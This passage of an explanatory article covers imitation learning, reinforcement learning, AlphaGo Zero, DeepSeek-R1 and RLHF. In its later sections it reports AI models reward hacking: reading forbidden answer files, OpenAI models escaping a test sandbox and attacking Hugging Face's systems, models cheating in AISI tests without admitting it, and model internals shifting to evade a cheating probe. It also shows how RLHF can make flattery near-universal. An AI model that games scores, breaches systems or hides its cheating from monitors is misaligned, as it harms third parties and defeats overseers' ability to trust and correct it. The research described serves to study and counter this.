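Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on linear growth in general under these conditions, even if it consults the expert during training and every mistake is recoverable. That removes the usual theoretical reason for preferring DAgger, but they still expect it to help in practice. For example, the quadratic term can return if no candidate policy matches the expert. They also construct a task where the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern and the second action can repair any error. DAgger can ignore the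 pattern and learn the repair, so it needs far fewer runs than cloning, which has to learn the pattern.

The experiments mostly fit the theory. The researchers scaled rewards so that an expert earned the same total regardless of the task's length. The shortfall then did not grow with length for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow when a model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences needed a more complex policy, which makes learning harder.

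Human demonstrators are rarely deterministic. If some drivers pass a skip on the left and others on the right, a learner that goes right where the recorded driver went left hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The learner has to estimate the probability of each action, and these estimates improve more slowly as recordings are added. In the worst case, the shortfall is proportional to T/√n instead of T/n, where T is the length of the task and n is the number of recordings. Keeping the shortfall constant in a task ten times longer then takes a hundred times as many recordings, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic expert. Consulting the expert during training can't remove this worst case. The number of recordings needed grows linearly with task length again if no single action, good or bad, can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount.

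### Steering angles and other continuous actions

These results suit moves in a game or tokens in a text, where the learner can pick exactly the expert's action. But a learned steering angle will nearly always differ from the expert's by some fraction of a degree. The chance of departing from the expert somewhere in a run is then close to one, so a bound on that chance is useless. The car's path depends instead on whether small departures shrink or grow. If its position error grows by 10 per cent a step, 1 millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. If the error shrinks by 10 per cent a step, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres, even with a new 1-millimetre error at every step.

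Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small copying errors can grow even in stable systems. They consider tasks where disturbances die away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does, and where the expert is deterministic and responds smoothly. For some of these tasks, any smooth, deterministic copy has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the best achievable error on the expert's recordings. Adding the same random noise to the copy's actions in every situation doesn't help.

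In the proof, the learner could be in either of two worlds, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert's policy keeps its own world stable but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well enough therefore risks applying the wrong corrections in one of the worlds, where they amplify its errors. In a simulation of such a system, cloning with squared error drifted badly. Sending no control signal, or random noise, gave larger errors at first but ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

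This worst-case result doesn't mean that every cloned robot will fail. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues used has continuous actions, and its shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. When the system is stable, a policy can also avoid the theorem's exponential error by making abrupt changes, using randomness that depends on the situation, or committing to several actions at a time. If the system is unstable without control, however, any method that learns only from the expert's recordings will have exponential error on some tasks, unless those recordings cover enough variation around the expert's usual path.

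*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two methods that roboticists already use to limit these errors. In action chunking, a policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out without checking the results until the end. In a stable system, this gives errors time to die away before the policy can amplify them. For systems that are unstable without control, the paper recommends adding random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. Both methods provably prevent exponential error growth under their respective conditions, and neither requires going back to the expert repeatedly. In a simulated humanoid task, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger, whose early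 policies performed too poorly to reach useful situations.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A cloned policy can also go wrong by responding to the wrong part of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One policy learns from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well. On the road, the policy with the extra information drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it also predicts braking very well.

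The brake light can be a very good predictor of braking. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. If the light lags by one frame, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of braking and on the first frame after it. That is 2 errors in 600 frames, or 99.7 per cent accuracy. But when the policy takes control, the light is off, so the policy doesn't brake, which keeps the light off and means the policy never brakes.

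With ten times as many recordings, the proportion of these revealing frames would be the same, so the shortcut would still be 99.7 per cent accurate. Watching for pedestrians would improve accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and is much harder to learn from images than checking whether a light is on, so training can settle on the light. More data may eventually overcome this if the images show what the driver was reacting to, but may never do so if they don't. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the expert brake and also turns on the light.

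de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games it appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies with this extra input had almost no error on unused recordings, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert more accurately and scored fewer points.

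They also cite an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. On recordings not used in training, a policy that received the car's recent path had a prediction error of 0.834, compared with 0.989 for a policy that didn't. But when driving, the policy with the recent path went only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the counts varied widely. The recent path reveals what the driver was just doing, as a brake light does. The study wasn't designed to isolate the cause, but it is good evidence that the problem arises even when nobody plants a misleading signal.

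An intervention separates cause from effect by breaking the usual link between them. If someone switches the brake light on by hand, the driver doesn't start braking, so the light can't be why she brakes. DAgger breaks the link less directly. When the learner drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the expert labels those frames "brake", so the shortcut of braking only when the light is on gives the wrong answer in a whole run of frames instead of one.

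de Haan and colleagues devised a more targeted method. They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs hidden, so that each subset represents a different guess about what the expert responds to. Then they either let these policies act and compare their total rewards, or ask the expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. On the two control tasks, running the policies identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. Expert questions also helped there, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which required hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. They didn't help on the Atari games. The method also depends on first separating an image into meaningful parts, and de Haan and colleagues validated it only in these fairly simple settings.

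*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) shows theoretically how much a learner can gain from an intervention. Yu constructs a set of environments with two possible actions. A learner that knows the exact distribution of the demonstrations, as if it had unlimited recordings, still chooses badly in at least one environment. A single informative trial of an action is enough for it to choose perfectly.

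### Practising with a teacher

DAgger takes a lot of an expert's time, and in driving it may require the learner to get into dangerous situations. A teacher that is itself a model can answer millions of questions. On-policy distillation, the extra stage in DeepSeek's recipe, builds on this idea by having a stronger teacher model score every token the student model writes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method's motivation to DAgger.

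*USA* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents this way, gives the loss as the average, over the student's own attempts, of

Σ [log π(yₜ | earlier text) − log π_teacher(yₜ | earlier text)]

where yₜ is the token the student wrote at position t. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The difference is 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the difference is −0.47, and training makes the token more likely. The sum leaves out text that came from the environment, such as an error message, because the student didn't choose it. Ordinary cloning also compares probabilities at every token, but on text that someone else wrote.

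Another approach is to let the student model start a task and have an expert model take over partway through. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) applies this to fixing software bugs. The resulting data show how to continue from positions the student reached itself. The student is then fine-tuned on the successful attempts. The paper concludes that effective training for these long tasks needs both complete expert demonstrations and data from the student's own attempts.

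Being able to solve a problem from a clean page isn't enough to make someone a good teacher. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a teacher has to work from whatever reasoning the student has already written, including its errors and dead ends. The paper therefore proposes training the teacher to reach correct answers from the student's partial attempts. The recoverability condition applies here too, because the teacher's skill determines how much harm a mistake does.

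Compounding error may also partly explain why this training goes wrong, since the student may reach situations where the teacher's scores are unreliable. Several recent methods respond by shortening the student's attempts or by giving some turns to the teacher. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this explanation by finding the late points in an attempt where an untrained student and its teacher disagreed most, then letting the teacher act from there. In every environment, the teacher got better results than the student did from the same points, even though compounding error should have left the teacher unable to act well there. The paper therefore calls compounding error an incomplete explanation. A teacher may know how to recover without its token-by-token scores conveying that to the student. This matters in practice because the training of two recent language models, MiMo-V2-Flash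 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, relies on this kind of scoring.

For robots, a model of the teacher's quality is harder to find, and if people make the corrections, their time limits the training. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human corrector with a search. The system starts with a cloned policy, then learns to predict the results of actions and to score how closely those results resemble the expert's. In use, the cloned policy proposes a short plan, and the system tests many small changes to it in the learned simulation. It carries out the first step of the best version and plans again. Periodically, it runs a DAgger round with the search as the expert, labelling situations from its own attempts with the actions the search finds and retraining the cloned policy on them.

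On 12 simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects using camera images, this system consistently did better than policies cloned from the same demonstrations. Giving the cloned policies 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This suggests that practice helps more than extra demonstrations, though the system also got attempts in the environment that the cloned policies didn't.

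*TAD* (2026) deals with robots that can practise but have no expert available to correct each attempt. Its method uses a fixed set of a teacher's runs, collected before the student starts training, and needs no further input from the teacher. A classifier trained on those runs gives the student feedback as it practises.

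## Learning by trial and error from a score

In DAgger and on-policy distillation, the learner makes its own attempts, but a teacher still has to judge each action. RL needs only a score for the attempt. The score can come from software tests or the final position in a game, so the developers don't have to know how to do the task well.

### From a score to an update

Behavioural cloning and the simplest form of RL change a policy's parameters, θ, in almost the same way:

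- Cloning: θ ← θ + η ∇ log π(a_human | s)
- RL: θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(a_own | s)

Here ∇ log π is the direction that raises the log-probability of an action fastest, η is a small step size, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. Cloning always raises the log-probability of the person's action, with a weight of one. The RL update, called a policy-gradient update, changes the log-probability of an action the system chose itself, with a weight equal to the reward minus the baseline.

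Suppose a language model makes ten attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the baseline is 0.2. Each success has a weight of +0.8 and each failure −0.2, so the update makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Suppose also that the model was choosing between two methods, only one of which works, and that a single parameter (the logarithm of the odds) controlled the choice. An update with a step size of 1 would then raise its success rate from 20 to about 23 per cent.

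The rule follows from the definition of an average. The expected reward is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all possible actions. Its gradient is the sum of r(a)∇π(a), which equals the sum of π(a)r(a)∇log π(a), because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. This last sum is an average over the system's own actions, so a program can estimate it by letting the system act. The estimate doesn't require the gradient of the reward, so any procedure that returns a number can provide the score.

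Subtracting a fixed baseline makes the estimate far less noisy without changing this average. The average stays the same because probabilities always add up to one, so pushing all of them up together has no effect. Without a baseline, if every run of a task earned between 100 and 101 points, each update would strongly reinforce whatever the system happened to try, good or bad.

The log-probability of a written answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a successful answer gets the same +0.8, including those in a paragraph that didn't help. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successful answers.

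Training on a score can correct a mistake that most people make. In the earlier chess example, 60 per cent of players took a pawn and lost the queen. Suppose an RL system starts from the same probabilities and plays the position ten times, losing the six games in which it takes the pawn and winning the other four. The baseline is 0.4, so taking the pawn has a weight of −0.4 and declining it has a weight of +0.6. Training therefore makes the system more likely to decline the pawn, as the minority of players did.

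If all ten attempts fail, however, the baseline is 0 and so is every weight, so the model learns nothing, even if some attempts came close. It also learns nothing if all ten succeed. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail ten times in a row 99 per cent of the time, so nearly all the computing time spent on that problem is wasted.

This is why imitation usually comes first. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes imitation as a way to get the pass rate above zero. He says developers generally avoid it after that, because a model's strengths differ from a person's and the model uses them best by learning from its own attempts.

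### Go without human games

Silver and colleagues (2016) first trained the policy network of the original AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to predict the moves of human experts, then used RL to adjust it towards winning. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

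A system that learns Go by playing against itself can start from nothing, because even a game between two hopeless players has a winner. The system therefore never faces a run of failures with no success to learn from. Its opponent also improves at the same rate as it does.

AlphaGo Zero did not use the policy-gradient update described above. It learned in a loop:

1. A network looks at the board and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win.
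2. Guided by the network, a search program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It spends more of them on moves that turn out well, and the share spent on each move gives a new set of probabilities, usually much better than the network's own.
3. The program plays a move drawn from the new probabilities, and repeats this until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the actual winner.

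The loss for the moves in step 4 is −Σ p_search log p_network, the same log loss used in cloning. The network imitates its own search, which acts as the demonstrator and improves whenever the network does.

To compare this with learning from people, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. It correctly predicted 60.4 per cent of moves in games kept out of training, a record at the time. It also predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to train. The same is true in chess, where Leela plays far better than the human-like Maia models but predicts human moves less well.

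After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and won 100 games to 0. The gain from dropping human data was smaller than that result suggests, because the new program also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

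A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. Its rating and those of other players were:

| Player | Trained on | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no search | Self-play | 3,055 |

The match against Master is more informative because Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started from human games and had some hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games therefore gave Master no lasting advantage and may have been a handicap, but the hand-made features could also have affected the result.

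AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn almost at once, only much later in its training.

Few tasks suit trial-and-error learning as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could simulate the result of any move perfectly and without risk. The rules also provided an indisputable score.

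### Reasoning trained on checkable answers

Mathematics and programming offer something similar, since a program can compare an answer with the known one or run code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large experiment with it. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. The company reasoned that human examples cap performance and might keep the model from finding better ways to think.

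For each question the model wrote 16 answers. One part of the reward checked the final answer, and another checked that the reasoning and the answer were inside the right markers. The reward did not score the reasoning itself. The baseline was the average reward of the 16 answers. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example with two successes out of ten, the weights would become +2 and −0.5. A single success out of ten would get +3 instead of +0.9, so rare successes get more weight.

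Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent.

The starting figure matters as much as the final one, because a model that gets a question right 15.6 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of 16 answers. The base model's training text already included a great deal of worked mathematics, so R1-Zero did without demonstrations only in post-training, whereas AlphaGo Zero used none at any stage.

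During reinforcement learning (RL), the answers from DeepSeek's model grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began checking its work and trying other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. People write "wait" when they notice a mistake, and several later studies suggest that base models already reflected in this way before RL. RL probably made this reflection more common because it led to more right answers, though DeepSeek presents the change as the model discovering how to reason.

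R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Mixing languages in the reasoning doesn't make the answer less correct, so the reward didn't discourage it. Training the model to copy human writing would have discouraged it, because people rarely write that way.

DeepSeek brought back human examples to make the reasoning of its next model, R1, easier to read. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, readable style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. In the next stage, which used RL, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred to read the result. Another round of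 fine-tuning and a second RL stage covered general tasks such as writing, using scores partly learned from people's preferences.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition. The extra stages made R1's reasoning readable, but it isn't clear how much they improved its mathematics, because the paper gives R1-Zero's score as 71.0 per cent and DeepSeek gives it as 77.9.

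### Whether a score can add new abilities

AlphaGo Zero encouraged the view that imitation is only a starting point. David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, made the case for it in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems trained on human data can't get far beyond what people already know, and that future systems will learn mostly by acting in the world and observing the consequences.

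Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL was giving language models abilities they had not already acquired by imitation. They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but at k = 256 it shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

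The two can move in opposite directions. Take a test with only two problems, and suppose that RL makes the model much better at one and removes its slim chance on the other:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

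A base model given hundreds of attempts could sometimes hit the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one set, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. The RL-trained model had sound reasoning for 23 out of 25. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

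They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's solutions, and found that these were among the solutions the base model was most likely to write itself. That check used only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k results. But together the findings suggest that RL mainly made the models more reliable at things they could already do.

This resembles the effect of low temperature on a copied policy, except that RL favours correct answers rather than common ones. Yue and colleagues also tested whether RL was simply making the answers less varied. When they raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems over many attempts, so lack of variety was only part of the reason. Six RL algorithms gave nearly the same results.

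Imitation did better on this test. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RL, starting from a much larger base model, so the fine-tuned model was copying what pretraining and RL had produced in another model. Whether a system can gain new abilities from imitation depends on the person or system it imitates.

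The policy-gradient update helps explain the result, because a problem the model never solves has no effect on training. To go further, a model has to turn success on easier problems into occasional success on harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do if training follows a curriculum, in which developers choose the order and difficulty of the problems. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero something like a curriculum automatically.

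AlphaGo Zero also shows that RL is not always limited to what the starting model could already do. Its starting network played at random, and no practical number of random games would include one played at its final level. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore applies to particular ways of training language models, as they acknowledge. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters with the methods available in early 2025, and left open whether much more training would change the result. They suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results, might lead to new abilities.

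The practical value of RL is less disputed. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 90%, the model no longer needs something to pick out its correct answers in order to be useful.

### Raising the score without doing the task

The update depends only on the attempt's score, so training will also reinforce behaviour that gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted. This is called reward hacking.

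Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and has access to a file containing the answer. In eight attempts it works honestly and succeeds four times. In the other two it reads the file and succeeds both times. The average reward is 0.6, so each success gets a weight of +0.4 and each failure gets −0.6. The attempts that read the file therefore average +0.4, while the honest attempts average −0.1. Training makes the model more likely to read the file and less likely to work honestly, and this can happen even when the gap in success rates is small.

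Eponon and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning inherited this weakness from behaviourism, which couldn't distinguish a learner who understood the rules from one who memorised the right answers.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* (2026) says OpenAI concluded that the models were looking for the answer to a test problem. METR, a research organisation that investigated independently, thought in its August report that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. On either account, the models attacked a real company to get a better result on a test.

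The UK's AI Security Institute tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat. According to the National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* (2026), when the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either, so reading it isn't a dependable way to catch them.

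These tests used finished models, so they don't show where the behaviour came from. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that it came from RL on final answers. Under such a reward, guessing an answer and then checking it always scores better than giving up, and a model that searched for the answer scores as well as one that derived it. The paper presents this as a conjecture and calls a controlled training experiment the natural test.

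### A penalty for the signal of cheating

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, includes a small experiment of this kind and a possible remedy. The study comes from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, and became widely known through a TIME article, *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026).

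The researchers trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on a puzzle where it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model saw only a range that contained the target. The exact number was in a separate file, which the researchers told the model not to open. A correct solution on the nth try scored 0.8 + 0.2/n, so solving the puzzle scored 1 on the first try and 0.84 on the fifth. Failure scored 0.

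In this case at least, training on the final answer caused the cheating. The model opened the forbidden file in about 15 per cent of attempts at first, and in every attempt within ten updates of ordinary RL.

To discourage cheating, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained one version on the model's activity during permitted and prohibited tool calls. They trained another on invented examples of honest and dishonest solutions to programming tasks, so the training examples don't have to come from the task at hand. The probe scores each attempt by the peak strength of its cheating signal. For each standard deviation the score was above the average for a group of 32 attempts, the researchers subtracted up to 0.4 points of reward, and they added reward at the same rate for scores below the average. At the full rate, an attempt that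 solved the puzzle at once but scored 1.5 standard deviations above average would earn 0.4 instead of 1. One that scored half a standard deviation below average would earn 1.2.

With this penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end of training it solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles without opening it. A penalty based on a random internal signal had no such effect, so the content of the signal mattered. Discarding the attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three training runs.

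The researchers then gave the same models chess puzzles, with the best move in a forbidden file and no further training:

| Training on the number puzzle | Opened the chess file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary RL | 99% | 1% |
| RL with the penalty | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

Both habits carried over to a task the models had not trained on. This is the more worrying result for ordinary RL, because it means cheating learned in one faulty training task can spread to others.

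Even the solutions counted as honest relied on a quirk of the number puzzle, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Nobody told the model this, but learning it was the only way to get full marks without the shortcut that the probe could detect. The penalty stopped only that shortcut.

Training against a probe can also make the probe useless. A model can lower the probe's score by no longer cheating, or by representing cheating internally in a way the probe misses. The second is easiest when gradient descent can work directly through the probe's score. In that version of the experiment, the original probe's accuracy at spotting cheating fell from 98 to 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, even though the cheating had stopped. When the probe affected only the reward, its accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. In every case, a new probe trained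 on the changed model reached 97 or 98 per cent, so the model still contained the information needed to detect cheating.

Nobody yet knows whether this would work for training the most capable models. Booth reports that the study used models about one three-hundredth as large. Goodfire, which rents its tools to AI companies, expects larger models to have clearer internal signals. Naomi Saphra, a Boston University researcher who did not co-write the study, told Booth that the method could be a breakthrough, but that its usefulness will depend partly on whether the gains justify the work people must do to find and interpret the signals.

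## Learning from human judgements of the output

A program can score a game of Go by its rules or check the answer to a maths problem. Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence or advice to a friend, but people who couldn't define or write a good letter can often say which of two they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to build a scoring method, then trains a system to score well.

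Human judgements also let developers select among the behaviours a model has copied. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about it but shouldn't state it as fact half the time.

### Turning choices into a score

RLHF usually takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on demonstrations. The result serves as the reference model.
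2. Let this model write several answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which they prefer. Fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number, to their choices.
3. Use RL to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The reward model in step 2 predicts people's choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference between them into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games in much the same way.

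The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), the same log loss used in imitation. Suppose raters compare a blunt answer with a flattering one, and 70 per cent prefer the flattering one. The average loss is smallest when σ(r_flattering − r_blunt) is 0.7, which makes the flattering answer's reward higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At this stage the reward model matches the raters' preferences, including their disagreement, just as the driving policy learned that 70 per cent of drivers passed the skip on the left.

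The formula assumes that one scale can represent everyone's preferences. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a mixed group of raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that cycle.

### How a majority taste becomes near-uniform behaviour

Step 3 looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

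π_ref is the reference model. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution. Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the whole expression becomes −β times the average of log[π/(π_ref e^(r/β))]. Apart from a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

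π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(r/β)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Now suppose the reference model gives the blunt answer 80 per cent of the time and the flattering one 20 per cent. Set the blunt answer's reward at 0, so the flattering answer's is 0.85:

| β | Flattery's weight multiplied by | Flattering share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 37% |
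| 0.5 | 5.4 | 58% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.9% |

At β = 1, a policy that always flatters gets a reward of 0.85 but a penalty of 1.61, so it does worse than the reference model. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.16, and the best policy flatters nearly everyone.

The objective isn't designed to reproduce the raters' 70 per cent. The policy would match that figure only if β happened to be about 0.38. With a smaller β, RLHF turns a majority preference into near-uniform behaviour, and the 30 per cent of raters who wanted a blunt answer almost never get one. A β of 0.1 isn't extreme, since Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment.

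RLHF makes the answers raters prefer more likely, even if the reference model seldom wrote them. If the reference model usually gives a blunt answer, lowering its temperature would instead make that answer even more common.

This solution cannot be computed directly for real text because there are too many possible answers. Developers usually approximate it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They subtract the penalty, β log(π/π_ref), from each answer's reward.

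### From backflips to chat assistants

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work on simulated robots and Atari games without using the games' own scores. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to choose the better clip. Meanwhile, the system kept practising and the reward model kept learning from the new choices. The researchers assumed that contractors would choose at random 10 per cent of the time.

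On eight robot tasks, the system nearly matched RL trained on the true reward after 700 comparisons. On the seven Atari games, it used 5,500 comparisons and had mixed results. It never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of RL trained on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

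The most persuasive demonstration was a task that had no existing score and for which a reward seems hard to write by hand. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and was now scoring play that was quite different. This is distribution shift again, and the remedy, similar to DAgger's, is to keep asking people about the system's current behaviour.

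OpenAI then applied RLHF to a general language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for RL, where the reward model scored the answers without human labels. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each comparison prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this was much faster than showing the pairs one at a time.

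The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Some of that gain came from the demonstrations, but the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time to a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, which is better evidence that the comparisons helped. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. RLHF lowered scores on some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL stage greatly reduced that loss without making the contractors like the answers less.

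Raters often disagreed. Contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and contractors who had produced none of it agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose judgements they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of new raters with 69.6 per cent. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater did, though a rater would still disagree with it in roughly one comparison out of four.

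These raters hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say that they fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and make no claim about human values in general.

### Fitting the policy to the comparisons directly

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a constant supply of new answers to score. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

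r = β log(π/π_ref) + a constant

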